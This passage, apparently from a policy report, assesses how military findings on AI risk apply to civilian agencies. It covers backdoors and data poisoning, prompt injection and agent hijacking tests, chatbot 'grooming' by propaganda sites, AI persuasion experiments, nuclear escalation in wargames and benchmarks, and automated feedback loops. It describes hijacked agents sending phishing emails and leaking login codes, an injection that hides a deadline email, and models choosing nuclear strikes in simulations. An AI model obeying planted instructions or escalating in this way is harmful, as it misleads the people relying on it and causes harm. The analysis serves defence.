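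The Pentagon's worry about models refusing requests also applies to civilian uses. A poison-control centre needs an assistant that will discuss lethal doses, but its supplier may suddenly tighten the rules on that subject to hinder bioterrorists. The centre should test which of its ordinary questions the model refuses, and repeat the test after every update.

Foreign control of the supplier is unlikely for an American agency that buys from an American company, but normal for a Swedish benefits office using the same model, because the supplier is subject to American law and American courts. Running a downloadable model on its own computers would protect the office from having it switched off, but the model could still contain a backdoor. A foreign state that controlled the developer could insert one directly, without planting poisoned text on the web.

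### Verdicts for a shared model and a purpose-built one

If an army and a customs service use the same language model, any backdoor the army finds in it is in the customs service's system too. The size of the risk may differ considerably, because if the attacker chose file paths from the army's computers as the trigger, the backdoor may never activate at a border post. The warning about dependence also carries over, since either customer can lose the supplier, but the harm from an outage has to be assessed separately for each function.

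The cargo scanner's classifier is a purpose-built model. If the developer trained it only on the agency's X-ray images, comments on web pages cannot affect it, so the finding about such comments does not carry over. That conclusion would have to be reconsidered if the supplier had started from a general image model trained on pictures from the web.

The risk of poisoning through the agency's own data carries over only by analogy. A smuggler's minute share of the scans may not offer much protection, because in the fine-tuning experiments the number of poisoned examples mattered and their share hardly did. Nobody has shown that the same holds for X-ray images. The smuggler also needs the scans to be wrongly labelled, and the customs service may do this itself. If it labels every load it has cleared as clean, each successful run with the same pattern of crates trains the next version of the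 classifier to treat drugs behind those crates as harmless. The customs service can prevent this by using only loads searched by officers as its clean examples, but an accomplice at the labelling contractor would be harder to stop.

Dependence on the supplier carries over to civilian AI, though the size of the risk differs. If the supplier disappears, the agency can keep running the classifier on its own servers, so the border does not close immediately. But smugglers change their methods, and a classifier that nobody can retrain will miss more of them each month.

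## Manipulation of AI assistants and of the officials who use them

Poisoning has to happen before a model finishes training, but an adversary can attack an assistant already in use by sending it something to read. Suppose a ministry consults the public on a new reservoir, receives 30,000 submissions and has an assistant summarise them. An adversary who wants to stop the reservoir can target the assistant by submitting text that it will obey or repeat. He can also target the officials who decide, using the assistant only to mislead them. These risks should be assessed separately, because the first attack depends on how language models work and the second on how people judge what they read.

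### Instructions hidden in a public submission

The ministry's assistant receives its instructions and each submission as one stream of text. The instructions might be to state in three sentences whether the writer supports the reservoir and why. Developers train models to give the customer's instructions priority, but this is a learned tendency and can fail. If someone writes in a submission that it should be recorded as the view of a medical association, the model may record it that way.

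In ordinary software, a programmer can avoid this problem by making a database treat everything in a certain field as plain data, even if it looks like a command, but a language model has no such field. Filters that search for suspicious phrases catch some attacks, but an attacker can word the same instruction in countless ways and in any language.

The damage from a prompt injection depends on how much the assistant reads at once and what it can do. If it summarises 30,000 submissions separately, an injection in one of them spoils only that summary. If it reads a hundred together to pick out the main themes, one planted sentence may change how it reports the other 99. If it can also answer letters, an injection could make it send one citizen's personal details to another.

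### What the hijacking tests measured

Security researchers call a prompt injection against an agent "agent hijacking". In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared Chinese and American models. According to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. The American models in the wider evaluation were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

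A ratio of 12 could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, and these would call for quite different precautions. Press coverage of the full evaluation gives some of the underlying rates. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* reports that attackers got DeepSeek V3.1 to send phishing emails in 48% of cases and GPT-5 in none. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that DeepSeek R1 attempted to leak two-factor login codes in 37% of cases, compared with 4% for the American models.

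The result suited the US government, which published it, and the Commerce Secretary presented it as evidence that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. A later test by the same centre was more favourable to a Chinese developer, which makes political bias a less likely explanation for the first result. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), testers placed attacks in the emails, calendar entries and documents of a simulated office. They used the most effective of 31 publicly available attacks for each model, task and route. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

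CAISI then had an automated system develop attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of attacks than other open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but fewer than the closed American models. This part of the test covered only one malicious task and one route, so it is weak evidence for ranking the models. CAISI also tested the American models with the safeguards their developers provide to the public, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded files on its own servers. Part of the difference may therefore come from filters around the American models.

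A benefits office that runs a downloadable model on its own computers would have to provide such filters itself. GLM-5.2's perfect score against public attacks also offers limited reassurance, because attacks developed for a particular model can succeed far more often, as they did against the older Claude model.

The contest in which attackers beat all 13 models at least once gives a better idea of what determined people can do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest rate, and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest. Gemini was also among the more capable models, so an authority cannot infer from a model's general ability that it resists hijacking.

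Most of the contest's scenarios also required the attack to stay hidden. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, so the user misses the deadline. The agent's log would show what happened, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

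They describe their rates as an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to a single message. Contestants could read the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to provoke, while a stranger writing to a ministry would have neither advantage. They also saw the agent's reply after each attempt. But the rates may be too low for a skilled attacker, because they are averages over all participants, including beginners.

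Even a low success rate matters when anyone can write in as often as they like. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. 200 submissions would hardly stand out among 30,000.

These rates apply to models from 2025. The organisers have repeated the contest with new scenarios up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) by the developer Reflection. Reflection is also sponsoring a competition against agents in the software that customers use. A ministry should learn more from that competition than from tests of the model alone.

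### Web pages written for chatbots

An adversary can also publish text online and wait for an assistant to find it. Many assistants search the web before answering and base their answers on the pages they find. If a page contains a false claim, the assistant may repeat it even if the page contains no hidden instructions.

The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, which is unconnected to the Russian newspaper. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes about 150 sites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Few people seem to read them. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one site. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, written for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by the researchers who coined the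 term "LLM grooming", argues that the network may be meant for language models. The article mentions only a "potential intent", and the low number of visitors is circumstantial evidence, since an unsuccessful propaganda site would also have few readers.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and found that some major chatbots cited its content. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found much less of this when it tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). In a further check, described as anecdotal in the UTS article, ChatGPT and Copilot were given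 two of NewsGuard's prompts, and they called the stories false and linked to fact-checkers.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references they found mainly to "data voids", subjects with little credible information. When nobody else has written about a claim, a search returns the pages of whoever invented it. Ridl, an online magazine about Russia, argues that the two studies are therefore compatible. Stories made up by a propaganda network are likely to fall into such voids, so a test built from them should produce more repetition than one built from widely discussed claims. Ridl also points out that NewsGuard did not fully disclose its method, while the academics described theirs in detail. But the academic study was small, with the 5% averaged over only 13 prompts.

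Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, distinguishes falsehoods that reach chatbots by accident, after spreading widely online, from deliberate attempts to corrupt the models. Both can mislead an official, but the distinction matters for predicting which subjects chatbots will get wrong, because an attacker can choose a subject that nobody else has covered.

A crisis creates such subjects. If a pumping station explodes at night, the adversary may publish the first detailed web page about it, and an official who asks an assistant what happened may receive the adversary's version. The 5% average would be a poor estimate of the risk at that hour. An adversary's page about the reservoir would have to compete with hundreds of others, because newspapers and engineers have discussed the reservoir for years.

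### Officials who receive AI-enriched intelligence

The clearest evidence on how senior officials treat such material comes from a study commissioned by Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals-intelligence agency, GCHQ, from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examined "AI-enriched intelligence", meaning findings that come partly or wholly from machine learning. CETaS spoke with 30 analysts and other officials in interviews and focus groups, then ran an exercise with 16 senior officials from several departments. The scenario was a threat to an election, and the officials received reports based on invented classifier output.

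The officials examined these reports much more critically than they would other intelligence. They wanted confirmation from sources they could interpret themselves, and they trusted AI more to notice that something had happened than to explain why. They would let it trigger an investigation, but would not take high-stakes action on its output alone.

The exercise did not test deception, so it offers a customs chief or a health minister only limited reassurance. Hughes and colleagues excluded attacks on the AI and tampering with it from their study. The officials who took part were cautious about AI in general, but that does not show they would notice if an adversary had manipulated a particular report. They also knew they were being watched, which the researchers acknowledge may have changed the officials' behaviour.

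The findings describe attitudes in the winter of 2023–24. Hughes and colleagues expected officials to ask for less assurance as AI became part of daily life, and government use of AI has grown considerably since then, at least in the United States. An authority should not assume that its staff are as wary as the 16 officials were. The officials in the exercise also knew that AI had contributed to the reports, but someone reading a summary in an ordinary case file may not know whether AI contributed to it.

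Hughes and colleagues proposed that analysts condense the technical measurements of an AI system into its accuracy and past consistency, and combine these in one rating of statistical confidence. Busy ministers need a rating this simple, but both measures describe only the system's past performance. If an adversary plants a document in the input today, a system with an excellent record will produce a false report with a high rating. To reflect this risk, the rating would also have to include a judgement of who could have influenced the input.

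The study also describes how decision-makers can anchor on a first report. If an early AI-enriched report predicts an imminent attack, they may continue to see a high threat even after human analysts have concluded that the risk is lower. The study bases this illustration on general research on bias, and the exercise did not measure the effect. If the effect is real, an adversary would gain most by supplying its version of events first, when data voids are also widest.

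### When the machine argues its case

An assistant can mislead officials with a false summary, but it can also try to change their minds through argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. In the experiments on political views, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a written conversation with a person or an AI model that tried to change their mind, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something non-political.

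| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, but they improved too little to rule out chance. In a separate experiment, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised donations to a children's charity by 6.6 pence per person, and AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

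AI was more persuasive than the debaters mainly because it said more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across groups, the number of claims closely predicted how far people changed their minds, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. Participants could hardly tell when claims were false, as the share of false claims had almost no correlation with their sense that the other side had made things up.

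Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted the participants again five to ten months later. The change produced by AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the change produced by people from 7.3 to 0.4. Fading gives little protection when an official signs a permit the same afternoon, but more when a decision takes months and several people have to agree.

The result could be stronger or weaker for officials at work than for these participants, who were online volunteers with no responsibility for the policies they discussed. Officials have colleagues, files and a duty to give reasons, and they usually know the subject. AI's lead was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less, so expertise may help a little. But an official with a heavy caseload has no time to check 37 claims.

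The AI in the experiment also had instructions to persuade, which a ministry's assistant would not normally have. An adversary would have to supply them through a prompt injection or by controlling the supplier. Even then, the assistant would need a real conversation with the official, because a summary skimmed in thirty seconds gives it little opportunity to persuade. An outsider could more simply use a persuasive model for his own correspondence with the permit office. The canvassers in the experiment cost £140 an hour, so AI could make patient, well-informed argument affordable for a lobby that could not afford to hire them.

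### Graded sources and open mailboxes

Intelligence services have long dealt with people who lie to them. British practice became stricter after official reviews of prewar intelligence on Iraq. The 2004 Butler review called for assessments to show how reliable their sources are and to distinguish confirmed facts from interpretation and speculation. Analysts learn to challenge information and seek independent confirmation, and a service can stop using a source that has misled it.

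A ministry running a consultation has to accept submissions from people it knows nothing about, and it can't ignore a citizen because his last letter was misleading. A benefits office must read the documents that claimants send, and an emergency control room has to take reports from anyone. Their staff usually look for error and fraud, but submissions written to manipulate the AI assistant rather than the staff are new to them.

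AI can erode the intelligence services' advantage. Hughes and colleagues warn that a model's output may combine sources of differing reliability. If analysts have graded ten reports and the assistant merges them into a paragraph, readers can match the grades to the claims only if each sentence still cites its source. Analysts can check the output by hand, but according to the study this may take up the time the AI was supposed to save.

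Public services have advantages of their own. A consultation lasts for weeks, so staff have time to compare a sample of the submissions with their summaries. If they check 2% at random and an adversary has planted 300 successful injections, the sample will contain about six of them. A single injection would escape the check 98% of the time, but it can do serious harm only if the assistant reads many submissions together or has the power to act. The ministry can also publish its summaries and invite corrections, which an intelligence service can rarely do. People whose views were left out may then complain, although the adversary will not complain about the summary of his own submission. A control room has neither the time for such checks nor a public that can correct its summaries, and in that respect it is worse off than an intelligence service.

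### Verdicts for the assistant and for the official

If an army finds that outsiders can hijack its language-model assistant, the possibility of hijacking carries over "as it stands" to a civilian assistant built on the same model, because both have the same weakness. The success rate and the harm carry over "with a different size". A public service should expect more attempts than a headquarters whose assistant reads only internal reports. The harm may be smaller for an assistant that only summarises, but it could be severe for an agent that pays benefits or dispatches ambulances.

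The military warning about web pages seeded with false claims carries over to civilian assistants that search the web, but the size of the risk differs. It is small for well-covered subjects and probably larger in the first hours of a crisis. The warning does not carry over to an assistant that reads only the agency's own files, unless the supplier adds a search function. False claims could still reach the model through its training data.

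Findings about the officials carry over only by analogy. The British exercise involved real senior officials, but nobody tried to deceive them. The persuasion experiments did test deliberate persuasion, though not on officials at work. A caseworker who reads 60 summaries a day is not much like the participants in either. The agency could measure the risk directly by placing a few summaries with known errors in a training copy of the case system and counting how many caseworkers open the original document before they decide.

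## Escalation in crises and between automated systems

An AI system can make a crisis worse even if nobody has attacked or manipulated the system. Suppose a neighbouring state seizes a fishing boat and a foreign ministry asks its AI assistant how to respond. The assistant may recommend a harsher response than an experienced diplomat would. It may also give sensible advice so quickly that ministers act before the embassy has reported. If both coastguards use software that automatically responds to the other side's patrols, more and more ships may gather without anyone deciding to send them.

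Defence researchers use the term escalation for three problems with different causes and different evidence. Harsher advice comes from the model and from the wording of the question, and researchers have measured it in hundreds of thousands of simulated decisions. Shorter time to decide comes from how governments organise their decisions, and the evidence for it is mostly argument. Chain reactions between automated systems can happen without any bad advice, and the best-known example happened on the stock market.

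### Language models in wargames

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which players choose moves turn by turn. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, let language models play all the parts. In each game, one model ran eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days, choosing each nation's daily moves from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models and started some games in peace, others after an invasion or a cyberattack. All five showed some escalation, most of them even from a peaceful start, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons. No people played, so the study cannot show whether officials would have escalated less.

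*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) did compare models with people. In its game, 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised the US president on a standoff with Chinese boats near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models simulated such teams in separate games. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o only 9. The models ordered ships to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but two of them also more often let an AI weapon pick out targets. The models could not imitate personalities either, and simulated pacifists played much like simulated "aggressive sociopaths". A ministry would therefore learn little from using such a model to rehearse a negotiation with a difficult government.

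The most alarming numbers come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), which tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 games totalling 329 turns. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

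The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that would have conceded something to the opponent. Threats seldom worked, as opponents backed down after only 25% of the nuclear-level moves.

Twelve of the games had a deadline, and deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from the effect of the scenarios' storylines.

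The game also simulated accidents by giving each nuclear-level move a 5–15% chance of being replaced with one up to three steps higher. Only the side whose move was replaced knew it was an accident. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In those two wars, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and a wider campaign of tactical strikes in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, though some of the paper's footnotes wrongly say that GPT-5.2 did too. Payne's tally of all-out wars includes accidents, so the 95% figure for tactical use may also include some.

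### Benchmarks with fixed questions

A benchmark puts the same questions to every model, so its results are easier to compare than those of a game. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the AI testing company Scale AI have published two on foreign policy. For the later one, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country and the wording. They asked eight models each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

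In half of the scenarios, which concern escalation, models had to choose between no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, and the threat or use of nuclear force. The two nuclear options together made up between 8% and 23% of each model's answers. ERNIE had the lowest share and GLM the highest, and both are Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in 2% or more of its answers.

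This seems hard to reconcile with nuclear use in 95% of Payne's games, but part of the gap is arithmetic. Payne counted games, and an average game contained about 31 moves by the two sides together. If every move carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the share of games with at least one such move would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

The rest must come from differences between the models and between the tests. GPT-5.2 was tested in both, so the choice of model cannot be the whole explanation. In Payne's game it faced an opponent that kept applying pressure, while in the benchmark it had to make only a single decision.

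For an official who asks a question only once, how much a model's answers vary may matter more than their average. A model's five answers to the same escalation question all agreed in only 43% of cases, and in 24% of cases they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. But a consistent model is not necessarily a restrained one, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers and also chose nuclear use most often.

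The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31% of cases for North Korea and in about 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and the models may be following them.

The earlier benchmark, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), is closer to the daily work of a foreign ministry because its 400 scenarios also covered intervention abroad, international agreements and alliances. When the only choice was between force and no force, three of the seven models advised the United States and Britain to use force more than half the time. No model did so for China, Russia or India. The United States thus received some of the most forceful advice in 2025 and the fewest nuclear recommendations in 2026.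 The two benchmarks used different questions and different models, so this is not a trend, but it is a good reason for a ministry in Stockholm or Ottawa to test models using its own country's name.

### How far to trust the simulations

The models may have made the harsh moves because they were acting out a Cold War drama. Payne told them that one of the leaders was unpredictable and tolerated high risks. He replies that each model kept its own style whichever side it played. This rules out the assigned side as what determined the behaviour, but the setting as a whole may still have encouraged brinkmanship. Rivera and colleagues, by contrast, told the models that their actions would have real consequences. The models still escalated, although they could probably infer from the eight nations named after colours that they were in a game.

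The rules of a game can also favour escalation. In Payne's game, the side that made the more escalatory move gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. A player who backed down while the other did not therefore lost territory. However, two copies of GPT-5.2 once played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert, so the rules did not make nuclear war inevitable.

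A related flaw of multiple-choice tests is that they leave out much of what diplomats do, such as consulting allies or making conditional offers. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their nuclear questions, models picked it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and in 14 of 24 on arms control. All 14 of those arms control answers proposed cooperation with conditions attached. A model that seems to reject arms control may therefore have lacked an option to accept it conditionally.

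Small changes in a prompt can matter even more than the menu. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power against an opponent without nuclear weapons. A launch guaranteed victory and carried no risk of retaliation. In an evenly balanced conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. When its side was already winning and had no need to launch, the results for three of the models were:

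| Model | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

Each figure is based on 30 runs. Japanese did not help with every model, and French made Claude more restrained but Gemini more aggressive. Adding a sentence to the English prompt that told Claude to write out its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%. When the sentence specified Japanese instead, the rate was 37%, even though the rest of the prompt was still in English.

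Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because some models refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. His percentages therefore describe moves in a game that rewards launching, not what a ministry's assistant would recommend in a real crisis. The size of the swings with wording and language is still relevant to the ministry. An official drafting a prompt cannot know whether an innocent phrase has made the advice harsher, and an assistant that passed its tests in English may behave differently in French.

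The models in all of these studies will soon be out of use, as Payne says of those in his own. An authority should therefore discard the studies' rankings of models quickly. The finding that models' behaviour depends on wording and scenario is more durable, because it has appeared in studies of several generations of models from 2024 to 2026. There is less evidence that models are harsher than people. Of the studies described here, only that of Lamparth and colleagues compared the two. Payne cites it as showing that the models were "significantly more aggressive" than the experts, but Lamparth and colleagues say only that they can be.

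Wording can also make a model less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the peaceful version of the game by Rivera and colleagues with a small model, Mistral-7B, and scored every action for severity. Asking the model to consider ways of de-escalating before it acted cut the average score by 57%. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, cut it by up to 48%. Adding advice from the research literature on escalation cut it by only 8%.

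Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence is narrow, since they ran each version ten times on one model and did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their aims. Restraint may also put a model at a disadvantage. GPT-5.2 lost all four of the open-ended games it played against other models in Payne's tournament, largely because its opponents came to predict that it would not respond. Lowering the temperature does not help when a model's most likely answer is harsh, because it makes that answer more frequent. The models in the 2025 benchmark differed widely even at a temperature of zero.

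### Foreign ministries, sanctions and attribution

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. These promises do not cover who or what prepares the options. Similarly, a foreign minister formally decides whether to expel diplomats or close a border crossing, but an AI assistant may have written the minister's briefing paper.

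The benchmarks apply almost directly to a foreign ministry, because their questions are of the kind it deals with. The harm is usually smaller than in war. A ministry can readmit a diplomat or reopen a border, although the other government will often have retaliated by then. The results are also less worrying on questions that don't involve force. In the 2025 benchmark, every model favoured cooperation in more than 75% of the scenarios on agreements for each of the five main countries.

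A ministry would normally ask a model for written advice rather than have it choose from fixed options. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) tested five models in this way and found that their recommendations varied far more than a change of phrasing would explain. They varied less when the question concerned a specific incident, perhaps because fewer responses were reasonable. An official would therefore do better to ask about a specific incident, such as the seizure of a boat, than about how to handle a neighbouring country in general, and to ask several times.

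A sanctions office is a less obvious case. The 2025 benchmark counted sanctions against foreign leaders as a middle option between doing nothing and a large intervention. Models chose the strongest option less often when a middle option was available. If a government asks an assistant to choose between inaction, sanctions and force, the assistant may therefore recommend sanctions partly because they are the middle option. Force is not among the proposals in a sanctions office, so the middle option there could be a shorter list of names. The office can test for this effect by adding or removing an extreme option and checking whether the recommendation changes.

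Mistakes in sanctions can provoke countermeasures and ruin people whose names only resemble those on a list. The office responsible can lift a sanction later, but a bank that has closed an account may not reopen it.

Authorities that attribute cyberattacks must identify the attacker and then advise whether to name it publicly. The experiments are relevant only to the second task. In the cyberattack games of Rivera and colleagues, the scenario specified which nation had attacked. Real attackers try to mislead investigators. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces pointing to North Korea, but the United States and Britain later blamed Russian military intelligence. An assistant that accepted such planted traces as genuine could lead a government to blame the wrong state, even if its advice was otherwise moderate.

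The same three authorities could also have less time for reflection. An assistant can draft a response within minutes, and officials who assume that the other side has one too may fear that responding slowly will put them at a disadvantage. Rivera and colleagues list speed among the usual arguments for such systems, but Elbaum and Panter consider it a possible weakness because leaders in a crisis often need to slow things down and consider how the opponent sees the situation.

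No experiment described here measures this effect on people. Payne's deadlines don't test it either, because they fixed the turn on which the game ended and did not give the models less time to think. The best support is historical. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers spent 43 recorded hours in meetings, and in that time the president turned from an air strike to a naval blockade. Payne's models produced about three times as many words as those meetings, but a machine can produce that much text without any person changing their mind.

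Civilian procedures are often slow, which gives officials time to decide. The European Union can normally impose sanctions only if all 27 governments agree. Western governments took about ten weeks to publicly blame Russia for the February 2022 attack on the Viasat satellite network. If an AI tool named a likely culprit within hours, a minister could still wait to announce it, but the name might leak, and he would then have to explain the delay. A small national office that can impose sanctions overnight has less of this protection than the EU.

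### From the flash crash to autonomous weapons

Some systems leave people no time to intervene. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes feedback loops, in which a system's output becomes part of its input and strengthens or weakens what happens next. Its main example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell by about 9% and regained much of the loss within half an hour.

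The two US market regulators reconstructed the events in a joint report. An investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value followed the American stock market. The program matched its pace to the volume of trading, regardless of price. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. As prices fell, many other automated traders withdrew and buyers became scarce. The exchange's software then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

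No single program had to malfunction for this to happen, and none of them needed machine learning. The danger came from the programs' speed and the way they reacted to one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that competition makes this speed hard to give up, because a firm whose trades wait for a person will lose to faster competitors. People can also exploit such programs. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he meant to cancel, which misled other traders' software. How much he contributed to the crash is disputed.

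In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre used the crash to reason about autonomous weapons. Rival armies, like rival traders, are under pressure to react faster than the other side. They keep their software secret, so neither can test how the two systems will interact. An unexpected interaction could turn an incident into a battle before a commander understands what is happening, which Scharre called a "flash war". A stock exchange can halt trading and cancel absurd transactions, but no comparable authority can halt a war, and deaths cannot be reversed.

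Scharre's argument thus applies a civilian finding to the military. The crash counts as an incident in use only for markets. For weapons, it serves as an analogy. The analogy is a good one because Scharre identifies both the shared causes (speed, secrecy and competition) and the missing safeguard. Researchers can look for the same causes in other civilian systems.

### Markets, power grids and cyber defence

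Financial markets still have all of these causes, and AI could add new ones. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models might take similar positions and then sell together in a shock. It also considered whether a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. The International Monetary Fund had advised regulators in October 2024 to review their trading halts with AI in mind. These warnings are arguments about future risks. In a 2024 survey by the Bank and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, firms said that only 2% of their AI uses made decisions fully autonomously.

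Markets are better protected than in 2010 because US regulators have extended automatic trading pauses to individual shares. A pause interrupts the loop and gives people a few minutes to look for the cause. It works less well if all firms restart the same model on the same data, because the model may sell again.

Power grids also contain many automatic devices that react faster than people, but they do not serve rival sides. They can still form a dangerous feedback loop, as they did in the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, which involved neither AI nor an enemy. High voltage caused generators to disconnect themselves for protection, which pushed the voltage up further and disconnected more of them. The system collapsed within about a minute.

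AI could create another loop through prices. Suppose 500,000 electric cars use the same charging software, which forecasts cheap power at midnight and starts charging them all at once. At 7 kilowatts each, they would add 3.5 gigawatts of demand, more than the sudden imbalance of 3 gigawatts for which continental Europe's grid keeps fast reserves. Unlike armies, a grid operator can set connection rules for everyone and simulate the devices together in advance. It could, for example, require the software to spread the starting times over an hour.

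Automated cyber defence is closer to the battlefield Scharre describes. Malware can spread through a network in seconds, so civilian defenders face the same pressure as military ones to let software respond on its own. An attacker can exploit this by disguising traffic as a hospital's. A health ministry's defence software then blocks the hospital, whose own software may treat the lost connection as an attack and cut off further partners. These blocks make patients' records inaccessible even though no one has counterattacked.

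Software that strikes back is more dangerous, because an attacker who disguises the source of an attack may cause it to hit a system in another country. In 2014 Edward Snowden told the magazine Wired that the US National Security Agency was developing a program called MonsterMind, which could retaliate automatically. He warned about this kind of deception. A civilian agency can avoid most of the danger by limiting its software to blocking and isolating machines on its own network. It should also list partners, such as hospitals and emergency services, that the software may not cut off without a person's approval.

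Harsher advice is also a concern here if a language-model agent chooses the countermeasures. The wargames give only a hint of what to test, because no model in them had to decide whether to watch an intruder, block them or shut down the network.

### Verdicts by function

The evidence behind the verdicts in this table is weakest for shortened time.

| Function | Harsher advice | Shortened time | Chain reactions between systems |
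|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | With a different size | With a different size | Not at all, while people approve each step |
| Sanctions office | With a different size | With a different size | Not at all, while people approve each step |
| Attribution of cyberattacks | With a different size for the decision to accuse; by analogy only for finding the culprit | With a different size | Not at all, while people approve each step |
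| Financial markets | Not at all | With a different size | As it stands for the possibility; with a different size for the harm |
| Power grid | Not at all | By analogy only | By analogy only |
| Automated cyber defence | By analogy only | As it stands | With a different size |
| Benefits office | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all |

A benefits office has no opponent who would answer its measures with harsher ones, and no competitor forces it to decide within minutes. Its AI assistant may still recommend a fraud investigation when a phone call would be enough, which can be a serious injustice. The office should treat such a recommendation as a decision error and measure it on its own cases, because a model's behaviour in a nuclear crisis does not predict how it will handle a claimant's late form.

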